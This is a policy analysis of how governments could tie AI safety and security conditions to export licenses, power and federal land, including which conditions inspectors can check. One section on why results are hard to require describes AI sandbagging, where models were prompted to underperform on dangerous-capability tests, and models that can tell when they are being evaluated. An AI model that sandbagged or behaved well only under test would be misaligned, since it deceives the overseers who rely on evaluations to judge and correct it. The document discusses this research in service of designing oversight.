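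The electricity discount works as a club benefit, but it is also industrial policy, because it creates demand for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers whether or not AI models become safer. Officials can check the condition by looking at which chips are in the servers, which is far easier than judging a developer's safety work. But the discounts do not prove that cheap power alone changes companies' choices, because Beijing was restricting foreign chips at the same time.

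A similar discount would probably have less effect on a leading American developer. At an illustrative $80 per megawatt-hour, electricity for a one-gigawatt campus running all year would cost about $700 million. Halving the bill would save $350 million a year, less than the campus in the earlier example would earn by opening one month sooner.

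## Which safety and security practices can be checked

Most security and safety practices are harder to check than the type of chip in a server. If officials cannot check a condition, dishonest companies will agree to it and do nothing, so only honest ones will pay to comply.

A practice makes a good condition if it passes five tests:

- An inspector can observe it, in person or through records.
- Two competent inspectors would reach the same answer.
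- A company cannot cheaply fake it.
- It tracks the risk, so a company that passes is less dangerous than one that fails.
- Checking it doesn't expose secrets, such as model weights or customers' data.

A requirement to post guards at the gate easily passes the first two tests, but guards cannot stop a hacker from copying model weights over the network. A requirement that every model be "safe" addresses the right risk, but inspectors could disagree about whether a model met it.

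### Protection of model weights

The best-known scale for weight security comes from the research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) describes 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
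| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of those agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An inspector can check many of the protections that would help a site withstand an attack, such as limits on how many copies of the model weights exist, how many people can read them and how fast data can leave the servers. The inspector cannot directly observe whether the site would survive a future attack.

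If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection. If the operator limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take almost 12 days, which gives staff time to notice. An inspector can check the limit by trying to send out a large dummy file. This test takes little effort, is hard to fake, and doesn't require access to the real weights.

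A more demanding check is to hire specialists to attempt a theft. Going by RAND's budgets, a realistic test would cost roughly $1 million for SL3 and $10 million for SL4. Both are small compared with the $500 million that a month's delay would cost the one-gigawatt campus in the earlier example. Nobody can realistically test SL5, and even an expensive test would be incomplete because private testers cannot lawfully bribe employees or tap telephone networks as a foreign spy agency might.

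An agency could require specific protections at the SL3 level today, and a yearly attack test by an approved security firm. For SL4, it would need help from intelligence agencies that know how foreign governments operate. A company's statement that it "meets SL4" would be a poor condition by itself, because two inspectors could easily disagree about whether it was true.

### Guards, staff and customers

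Physical controls are the easiest to check. Inspectors can walk the site, try locked doors and compare badge records with camera footage. Commercial auditors already do similar work for cloud customers, often once a year.

Personnel controls are harder to check. An auditor can compare the list of people allowed to reach the model weights with the access logs, and ask why each person needs access. The auditor can also confirm that the company ran background checks, but a clean check does not prove that an employee is loyal. A condition that limits how many people have access is more useful because it leaves fewer people for a spy to recruit.

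To assess customer screening, auditors can check whether an operator collected ownership records and searched the official blacklists. It is harder to establish who uses the chips, since a Chinese company could rent them through a shell company in a third country. Officials could test the screening by setting up a company with a traceable Chinese parent and trying to rent chips through it. The test would cost little, and an operator that only filled in forms would probably fail it.

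Usage logs would provide better evidence, but they can expose customers' business secrets. An independent auditor could read them on site and tell the government only whether a customer's use matched its contract.

### Counting chips and checking their location

Chips are physical objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count a sample. If a fraction *f* of the servers is missing and an inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

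1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the servers are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. At five minutes per server, two inspectors would need about a day and a half. An empty case with a convincing label could fool them, so they should also make each server run a calculation that only the right chips could finish in time.

Visits must also be unannounced. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that companies can move incriminating equipment before a scheduled inspection.

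Between visits, software can estimate a chip's location from how quickly the chip replies to a signal. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to a distance of at most 100 kilometers. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

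A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can delay a signal from a chip that never moved. The method is also imprecise near borders. A 5-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from a chip in the Chinese city of Nanning, about 330 kilometers away. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy, or another computer could answer in its place.

These location checks would catch smugglers who declare a permitted destination, often in Southeast Asia, and then reship the chips to China. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* describes this as smugglers' usual tactic, though GeoComply sells location software and would gain from a requirement to use it. The checks would not catch a Chinese company renting chips that stayed where they were supposed to be.

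### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check for exported chips through the Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

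Faisal reports that on December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the act to this year's defense bill. The act was not yet law as of December 5.

Under the committee's text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company attestations and location signals. Commerce could choose just one, so the law's usefulness will depend largely on its choice. Location signals are much harder to fake than attestations, which rely on a company's word, and random inspections could catch most of what the signals miss.

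The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

Other evidence supports Foster. NBC News reported that Nvidia had announced technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that the developers of delay-based checks have demonstrated them on Nvidia H100s. These demonstrations show that the basic method works, though tracking millions of chips whose owners may try to cheat is harder.

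The bill would not let officials switch off a smuggled chip. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. The advocacy group supports this limit, which addresses Nvidia's worry about "backdoors". Officials who find a chip missing would therefore have to respond in another way, such as stopping the next shipment.

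### Access for outside testers

CAISI can easily confirm whether a developer gave it access to a model before release. CAISI and its British counterpart have done pre-release testing since 2024, when they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Biden's lease terms would have made an agreement on evaluations a condition of using federal land.

It is harder to check whether the testers had enough access. If they see only the finished product, its refusals may hide what the model can do, and users will have far longer than the testers to get around them. A good condition would specify how long the testers get and require the developer to provide a version with the safety filters off and share its own test results.

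Testers also need to know that the public will get the model they tested. A developer could give CAISI a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. An auditor could later compare this fingerprint with that of the released model without seeing the weights. Developers often update their models, so the condition would have to specify which changes require a new test.

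The main burdens of testing are the testers' salaries and any delay to the release. CAISI could do the testing for a few developers, but it would need more specialists if every data center license came with a testing agreement. It could also approve private testing organizations, which would raise the question of who pays them.

### Safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for identifying and managing dangerous abilities in its models. Anyone can check that a framework exists. Checking that the developer follows it requires access to internal records, and judging whether it is strict enough requires an agreed standard, which does not exist yet. A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient framework. Officials could require the developer to announce changes in advance and keep the old version in force until an auditor has reviewed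 the new one.

Officials can check that an incident report arrived on time, but they cannot easily detect an incident that nobody reported. A company with ten reports may be more dangerous than one with none, or it may search harder for incidents. If officials punish companies for the number of incidents they report, companies will report fewer. A reporting condition should therefore penalize concealment and lateness, and auditors should compare the reports with internal logs.

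Employees are often the only people who know about a hidden problem. An auditor can read employment and exit contracts for clauses that would punish someone for talking to the government. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI's exit agreements included a clause that put departing employees' vested equity at risk if they criticized the company. It is harder to prove that a manager did not retaliate less openly, but employees can at least have a confidential channel to officials.

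Congress has so far moved faster to protect people who report smuggling than people who report safety failures. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill that NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) describes as a way to stop American chips from reaching China. Another law, or a condition in a lease or license, would have to protect someone who reported a skipped safety test.

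### Independent audits

Checking most of these practices requires an auditor with access to non-public information. Developers have begun to accept the idea of auditing. In April 2026, OpenAI suggested auditing and incident reporting in a policy paper. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that these were good ideas, but he criticized lobbying by a political group with ties to OpenAI's leaders. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards, according to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

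Auditors can already confirm facts such as who has access to a model's weights, whether a developer ran a test and whether managers followed their own rules for approving a release. They would have more trouble judging whether a model is safe, because experts disagree about how to measure that.

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to please it. An agency could instead assign an auditor from an approved list and charge the developer a fixed fee. Three full-time auditors at an illustrative $400,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. Giving auditors access to the developer's secrets would probably be a greater obstacle than the fee, so auditors would have to work on its premises and agree not to join a competitor for some time.

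### Why results are harder to require than procedures

Officials might prefer to require a result, such as a model that refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. But a developer could reach that number by training the model on the test questions, and the model might still answer the same questions when they are worded slightly differently.

A developer can also make a model look weaker than it is. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary tests. If a high score on tests of dangerous knowledge brought extra security duties, a dishonest company would have a reason to lower its model's score.

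The model may also behave differently when tested, even if its developer has not instructed it to. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model that can recognize a test could behave well only during tests, although the study did not show models doing this.

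Procedures are easier to verify. Officials can confirm that CAISI had a model for 30 days, that its testers could turn off the filters and that the developer answered their findings in writing. But a developer could complete every step and still release a dangerous model. Test results are still a useful reason to look more closely. Officials could require stronger security for a model's weights after a high score on a weapons test, but a low score would not by itself excuse the developer from any requirement.

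### The dispute over perplexity

A precise measurement can still fail to capture what it is meant to measure, as a recent proposal shows. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026) proposed using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

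Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called loss. They measure it after the model has learned from huge amounts of text (pretraining) and before it learns from rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning).

Comparing developers' perplexity scores takes care because their models divide text into pieces, called tokens, in different ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the choice of tokens and training data changes the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each needing 100 bits to encode it. A model that divides the passage into 25 tokens uses 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2<sup>4</sup> = 16, while one that divides it into 20 tokens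 uses 5 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. Measuring per character on a shared set of texts would fix most of this problem.

On December 4, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The last column here applies an illustrative minimum allowed loss of 0.89.

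| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |

The limit would block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, the most capable of the four. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

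A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones. Pachocki did not name anyone to do this.

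Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could produce less safe models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, adds that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed reinforcement learning environments to some recent incidents.

A limit would still slow progress somewhat. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that capability grew about 52% as fast among open models with the same perplexity as it did among the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models followed the same pattern, a limit could roughly halve the speed of progress but could not stop it. The effect could be smaller, because developers might shift more effort to reinforcement learning once the limit applied.

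The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and wanted other measurements alongside it. Kaplan would keep loss data but add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants the companies to host outside auditors. Larsen and colleagues think even a simple perplexity limit would be better than no limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

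Perplexity does well on the observation test and, when measured on a shared set of texts, on the agreement test. Of the other three tests, it does worst on tracking the risk. It is only moderately hard to fake, and publishing it gives competitors useful information, as Pachocki admitted.

Limits on computing power have a similar flaw. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws on the assumption that AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs. Faisal reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights would therefore not have covered them.

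### Conditions for one data center

Suppose BIS licenses 20,000 chips, in 2,500 servers, for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. A Malaysian company owns the data center and rents all of it to one frontier developer. Both companies sign the license conditions because the owner controls the building and the developer controls the models.

| Condition | Evidence required | Interval | Response to failure |
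|---|---|---|---|
| Chips stay on site | 300 random servers present and able to run a test calculation | Surprise visits, twice a year on average | Full count within a week; no new chips until it is complete |
| Chips stay in the country | Signed replies to location signals | Daily | Explanation within three days, then a visit |
| No unapproved users | Contracts, ownership records and usage logs | Quarterly, by an auditor | Cut off the user; review all other accounts |
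| Weights are hard to steal | Access lists, limits on outgoing data and an attack test at SL3 | Lists quarterly, attack test yearly | 90 days to fix the problem; remove the weights at once if it is serious |
| CAISI can test models | CAISI's confirmation of 30 days' access with filters off, plus a fingerprint of the weights | Before each major release | The model may not run at the site until CAISI has had access |
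| The developer reports incidents | Reports within 72 hours of discovery, compared with internal logs | Log review twice a year | Penalty for concealment, and monthly reviews for a year |
| The developer follows its safety framework | An auditor's review of release decisions | Yearly, and after any change to the framework | A published finding and a deadline to correct it |

Surprise visits need a random schedule. If BIS always visited once between January and June, an operator that had a visit in February would know not to expect another until July. BIS could instead give each month a one-in-six chance of a visit. That averages two visits a year, and the operator can't predict the next one.

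The response should depend on how strong the evidence is. One slow location signal probably means a network problem, so it justifies only a request for an explanation. A missing server is much stronger evidence and justifies holding back the next shipment. The testing condition requires access rather than a passing score, which would be easier to game. If CAISI found something alarming, it could warn the developer and the government, but these terms alone would not block the release.

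Checking all this would cost about $2.4 million a year, not counting CAISI's own staff. That is about 0.4% of the price of the chips, which would cost $600 million at $30,000 each. Two one-week visits by two inspectors would cost $40,000, at $10,000 per inspector per week. The attack test would add about $1 million, four customer audits about $200,000, and three full-time safety auditors $1.2 million. The developer would spend much more on the protections, and it could lose even more if CAISI had too few testers to start on time.

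## Keeping conditions in force after access is granted

Officials can use inspections to check whether an operator is keeping its promises, but they also need something to withhold if it isn't. At first, that is access itself. Once they have granted it, their leverage depends on which side has committed something it cannot take back.

### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described this problem in his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*, using examples from mining and oil. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain the argument in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. A mining company has more bargaining power before it invests, because it can go to another country and has skills the host country lacks. The host government therefore offers it generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it, and the government can raise taxes,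 add conditions or even seize the property. The government also needs the company less as local firms learn the business.

Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms become obsolete once the company has sunk its money. By his last book, in 1998, he had summed up what host governments ask at that stage as "What have you done for me lately?" (Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*).

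With exported chips, the US government is in the mining company's position. BIS can demand a lot before it approves a shipment, but it cannot easily get the chips back afterward.

A developer on federal land is in that position. Suppose the one-gigawatt campus from the earlier example stands on a federal site, and its chips have four years of useful life left. At $6 billion a year, they will earn $24 billion. If the developer lost the lease, it could move the chips to a rented building, but it would lose a year of income and pay $1 billion a year in rent for the other three, so it would earn only 3 × ($6 billion − $1 billion) = $15 billion. It would therefore accept up to $9 billion in new costs to stay. A signed lease should prevent the agency from imposing most such costs, but the agency may still control renewals, permits and permission to expand.

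Power contracts fall between these cases. A utility builds lines and substations for a campus, and the developer builds the campus around that connection, so neither can move its investment. Ohio requires data centers to make minimum payments, which protect the utility if a customer leaves early.

Long contracts have not always kept such arrangements stable. Woodhouse's *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux* studied private power plants in developing countries, which often sold electricity to state utilities under long-term contracts. Investors, many of them foreign, built plants in more than fifty countries. Results varied widely, and investment fell sharply after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s.

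### When the bargain shifts

Vernon's theory fitted the early 1970s well. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count of at least 1,535 firms that developing countries forced foreign owners to give up between 1960 and 1976. Seizures then became rare. *Extant Literature and Hypotheses* (Vivoda, 2008) cites 83 cases in 1974 alone but only 11 from 1981 to 1992.

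Later studies found that companies could often protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Its competitor Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, got nothing. Oil companies in Canada defeated a national energy program by moving drilling rigs abroad, canceling new investments and getting help from the US government.

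Manufacturers kept their original terms with host governments better than mining companies did, especially in high-technology industries. Eden and colleagues explain that factories are usually smaller and easier to move, and that manufacturers' knowledge is harder for local firms to copy. A company can also protect its terms by regularly bringing in new investment, products or technology. The US government could use new chips in the same way, since an operator that wants next year's model has a reason to honor the conditions on the chips it already has.

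In Mexico's car industry, power shifted away from the government over time, contrary to Vernon's prediction. The government was strongest before the foreign carmakers entered, because they wanted access to its market. Once the carmakers had built ties with local suppliers and other businesses, those businesses depended on them and lobbied for them. An agency that plans to lease land now and add safety terms later could have the same trouble. By then, construction firms, workers and local officials may want the campus to keep growing, whatever its safety record.

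Thomas and Worrall disagree that manufacturing is an exception. In their model, the host country's share of the gains tends to rise over time even when nothing about the industry changes, so a company would need strong advantages to prevent this. The evidence from Mexico does not directly contradict them, because local allies could be such an advantage. But it does make timing alone a poor guide to who has power, and one also needs to know what each side still needs from the other.

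### One large grant or yearly installments

No court could force a host government to keep its promises, so Thomas and Worrall looked for agreements that each side would keep out of self-interest. Their reasoning also applies to an operator whose chips are already beyond BIS's reach.

Suppose BIS is willing to approve chips that would be worth an extra $500 million to a foreign operator. Following the conditions costs the operator $60 million a year, mostly in income from customers it has to turn away. If BIS approves all the chips at once, the operator can save $60 million a year by breaking its promises. It has no financial reason to comply unless it fears fines or wants more chips later.

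BIS could instead approve five installments, each worth $100 million on delivery, at the start of each year. If the operator breaks the conditions, it does not get the next installment. It therefore complies when

*c* < *g* / (1 + *r*)

Here *c* is the year's compliance cost, *g* is the value of the next installment and *r* is the operator's discount rate. At a 10% rate, the next installment is worth 100 / 1.1 = $90.9 million today, which is more than the $60 million cost of compliance, so the operator complies.

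If computing power became scarce, prohibited customers might offer so much that turning them away would cost the operator $95 million. The operator would then do better by cheating, and BIS would have to offer a larger next installment or use another penalty.

The installments also give the operator no reason to comply in the fifth year, once the last one has arrived, so it stops complying. Anticipating this, BIS might cancel the fifth installment to avoid supplying a likely cheater. But if the operator expects that, it has no reason to comply in the fourth year either, and the same reasoning can then extend back to the first year. BIS can prevent this by binding itself to deliver the fifth installment if the operator complies in the fourth year, though it would still need another way to enforce the conditions in the fifth.

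An open-ended program has no known last installment, and it makes permanent exclusion a powerful threat. If an operator expects to receive a $100 million installment and spend $60 million on compliance every year, it gains $40 million a year, which is worth $400 million today at a 10% discount rate. A 15% chance of losing that would cancel out the $60 million saved by cheating for one year. If the penalty were only the loss of the next installment, the chance of losing it would have to be 66%.

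Permanent exclusion, though, gives an operator no reason to keep its remaining promises, because it has nothing left to lose. In 1963, for example, the United States cut off aid to Sri Lanka for nationalizing the fuel distribution facilities of American oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalized almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost the aid. Suspending one delivery until the operator fixes the problem gives it a reason to cooperate.

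### Why later installments should be larger

An operator with more chips is probably more tempted to cheat, because it can rent more of them to prohibited customers. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year for every $100 million of chips delivered so far, and the operator is due to receive $500 million of chips over five years. Equal installments would deliver $100 million of chips each year. Growing installments would deliver $60 million, $80 million, $100 million, $120 million and then $140 million.

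The percentages below are the smallest chance of losing the next installment that would deter the operator from cheating.

| Year | Compliance cost, equal installments | Chance needed | Compliance cost, growing installments | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | 22% | $12 million | 17% |
| 2 | $40 million | 44% | $28 million | 31% |
| 3 | $60 million | 66% | $48 million | 44% |
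| 4 | $80 million | 88% | $72 million | 57% |

In the fourth year of equal installments, inspectors would have to catch nearly every violation, and BIS would have to punish nearly every one they caught. Growing installments leave more room for missed or unpunished violations, but they don't solve the problem of the fifth year, when no later installment remains.

Installments are worth less to the operator than immediate delivery because it has to wait. At the start, five equal installments are worth about $417 million to it and growing installments about $401 million, compared with $500 million for immediate delivery. A stronger threat therefore makes the offer less attractive, and an operator with a good alternative might refuse it.

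Companies have used similar schedules against governments. In Canada, Imperial Oil canceled an oil project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced its energy program. It later resumed the project in six stages to make sure, one executive explained, that "the incentives are still there." Thomas and Worrall also cite chemical companies that spread out their investments, accepting some loss of efficiency, so they would have something new to offer when governments pressed them.

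### Ways to restore leverage

Officials have other ways to enforce conditions after they grant access. Most make investors less certain about what they are buying.

| Remedy | What makes the threat believable | Cost to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable licenses | The operator will soon need approval again | Lenders cannot count on approval beyond the current term |
| Staged deliveries | The operator needs the next batch and cannot easily replace it | Slower growth, and possibly half-empty buildings |
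| Inspection rights | Refusing entry has an automatic penalty | Usually small if inspectors protect customers' secrets |
| Lease termination | The agency could find another tenant or use for the site | Very high, because the buildings cannot be moved |
| Repayment clauses | The recipient has money or property that a court can reach | A possible debt that lasts for years |
| Deposits | Someone independent already holds the money | Money tied up, and a risk of unfair forfeiture |
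| Control over maintenance or software | The equipment soon needs help that only approved suppliers can give | A risk that a political dispute will stop the equipment |

Renewable licenses, like VEU status, give BIS little leverage over a data center operator that already has all the chips it wants. If the operator is still expanding, a longer license with a yearly compliance review would give lenders more certainty than a one-year license. BIS could promise to renew the longer license unless an inspector found a serious violation.

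Staged delivery could also work for land. The Energy Department has signed only the first part of a phased lease at Portsmouth, so it could ask for security or testing terms before releasing later parts. The department would have leverage only if SB Energy needed more federal land, and the company apparently plans to build mostly on private land.

Inspection rights provide evidence but don't impose a penalty. A contract should therefore count refusal of entry as a failed inspection and delay the next delivery until inspectors get in. Otherwise, an operator with something to hide would refuse entry and argue about it.

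Terminating a lease is a severe penalty, but the threat of it is often not credible. An agency is unlikely to close a campus worth tens of billions of dollars because its tenant filed an audit late, especially if hospitals or the military use models that run there. A rising rent surcharge or a ban on expansion would be easier to impose. The lease could reserve termination for listed violations, such as knowingly giving a foreign government access to model weights, and give the tenant time to fix lesser problems. Lenders would want the right to bring in a new operator before the government took back the site.

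Repayment clauses, which Congress used in the CHIPS Act for subsidized chip factories, fit loans and grants better than licenses. A company can return money, but a year's head start on its competitors has no obvious price, so the contract would have to set one in advance. Early power was worth up to $6 billion at the campus in the earlier example, so having to repay $50 million would be a weak deterrent.

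A deposit that the operator forfeits if it cheats can help with the last installment. Suppose the operator would save $60 million by cheating in the final year and expects a 50% chance that officials will catch it and prove the case. With a deposit of more than $120 million, its expected loss from cheating would exceed the savings. If the deposit earned 4% interest while the operator's other investments earned 10%, holding $120 million would cost it about $7.2 million a year. An independent bank should hold the money and an arbitrator should decide who gets it, because an agency that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to find violations.

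Fines work in a similar way if the government can collect them. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over allegations that they had exported chipmaking equipment without licenses. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), this was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. On the same basis, the maximum fine for 20,000 chips at $30,000 each would be $1.2 billion. A 5% chance of paying that would cancel out a $60 million gain from cheating. But an operator with no American property, suppliers or customers might never pay, so fines are more useful against Microsoft than against a small firm in Southeast Asia.

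Control over maintenance and software has a precedent in older investment deals, in which companies discouraged seizure by using technology that the host country could not easily run without them. AI data centers need replacement parts and software updates, but chips can keep working for a long time on the software they already have. A remote shutdown would be more effective, but it would alarm foreign customers, and the proposed Chip Security Act would not require one. Withholding security updates is a poor substitute because it would make the servers easier to hack and could expose the model weights that the conditions were supposed to protect.

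For an expanding foreign operator, staged deliveries backed by surprise inspections and a deposit look like the best combination, because officials can withhold later deliveries or the deposit without shutting down a working data center. On federal land, the government already has considerable power over a developer once the developer has built there. Clear limits on that power may do more to attract tenants than another penalty would.

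### Whether companies can trust the government

Installments work only if complying changes what the government does. Let *a* be the chance that an operator gets its next installment after complying. Let *b* be the chance that it gets the installment after a violation because officials miss the violation, forgive it or drop the condition. The operator complies when

*c* < (*a* − *b*) × *g* / (1 + *r*)

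In the example with equal installments and a constant compliance cost of $60 million, suppose *a* is 95% and *b* is 20%. Complying is worth 0.75 × 90.9 = $68.2 million, so the operator complies. Now suppose *a* falls to 80% and *b* rises to 35%, changes that would not seem large to officials in Washington. Complying is then worth $40.9 million, so the operator cheats.

American officials revoked the VEU status of the chip factories in China without accusing them of breaking its conditions, which gives companies a reason to lower *a*. The July 2026 rule let G42 buy chips without the licenses that had imposed security conditions on it, which gives companies a reason to raise *b*. A company that saw both cases might conclude that its access depends more on alliances and trade policy than on its own conduct.

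Trade talks have interrupted other controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign company at least 50% owned by them. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS suspended the change less than two months later because of negotiations with China and postponed it to November 10, 2026. As with the Diffusion Rule, a company that complied early would have lost out to competitors that were slower to comply. The firm also sees officials increasingly using export controls as a foreign policy tool, rather than mainly for national security as before.

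Rewards for compliance can also arrive late. BIS processed license applications more slowly on average in 2025 and early 2026, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. An operator that has built a hall for its next installment of chips pays for an empty building while it waits. The bureau has more money for enforcement, including a $44 million increase for the 2026 budget year, but catching more violators won't help much if compliant companies still wait months for an answer.

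Some uncertainty about future access can encourage good conduct. Just Security notes that the decision to favor the UAE could be reversed if relations in the region change or new leaders take over in Washington. G42 might therefore keep its security controls in case it needs licenses again. This incentive is strongest for controls a company has already paid for, and much weaker for starting an expensive program or continuing to turn away profitable customers.

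Officials can promise to compensate companies for rule changes unrelated to the companies' conduct, though they cannot promise never to change a rule, because threats and elected governments change. Suppose an operator spends $100 million on security equipment that both sides expect to last five years, and the government withdraws the operator's benefits after two. A contract could entitle the operator to three-fifths of what it spent, or $60 million. Investing early would then be less risky for the operator, and officials would have to include the payment in the cost of changing a rule.

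Some conditions should also stay in force if the export rules change. A supplier could write audit and customer-screening duties into its sales contract, so that they would still apply to chips already delivered even if later shipments needed no license. A supplier that wants more sales may prefer not to enforce the contract, but giving an independent auditor the right to start arbitration would reduce this conflict of interest.

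Long contracts also need a way to adapt. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that investment treaties now make it hard for governments to renegotiate resource contracts, so the first contract must provide for future events. But Vivoda cites research on large infrastructure concessions in developing countries, which typically run for 15 to 30 years but are renegotiated after an average of 2.1 years.

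A lease for an AI campus could let CAISI update the security and testing requirements every two years, as long as the cost of new requirements stays within a yearly limit that the tenant accepts when it signs. With a limit of $50 million a year, new requirements could cost the tenant at most $1 billion over a 20-year lease, which its lenders could factor in from the start. Requirements that would exceed the limit would need the tenant's agreement or a new law.

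## Conditional benefits compared with direct regulation

A condition on access to chips, power or federal land tends to lose force once a developer has that access. A law requiring every frontier developer to protect its model weights and test its models would stay in force afterward, and it would cover companies that never wanted the government's help. But Congress would have to pass the law, and the law would have to survive challenges in court.

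### Coverage, speed and cost

In the earlier example, a developer that joins the safety coalition gives up 10 and provides a benefit of 4 to each of the five developers, including itself, so a club benefit must be worth more than 6 to attract it. Suppose export licenses are worth 8 to the two developers that build abroad and only 3 to the three that build at home. Only the two that build abroad join, and each ends up with 2 × 4 − 10 + 8 = 6. The three that stay out give up nothing and get 2 × 4 = 8 each.

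If a law bound all five developers, each would end up with 10, as in a full coalition. Even the holdouts would be better off than before, so a company that rejects a condition might sincerely support a law with the same terms. The law would still need enforcement, because a developer that ignored it would save 6. A fine of 20 would deter that developer only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 30%.

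| | Conditional benefit | Direct regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies that want the benefit | Every company the law can reach, including holdouts |
| Speed | Weeks or months if an agency already has the power | Often years, including new rules and lawsuits |
| Legal authority | Existing power over the benefit | Usually a new statute |
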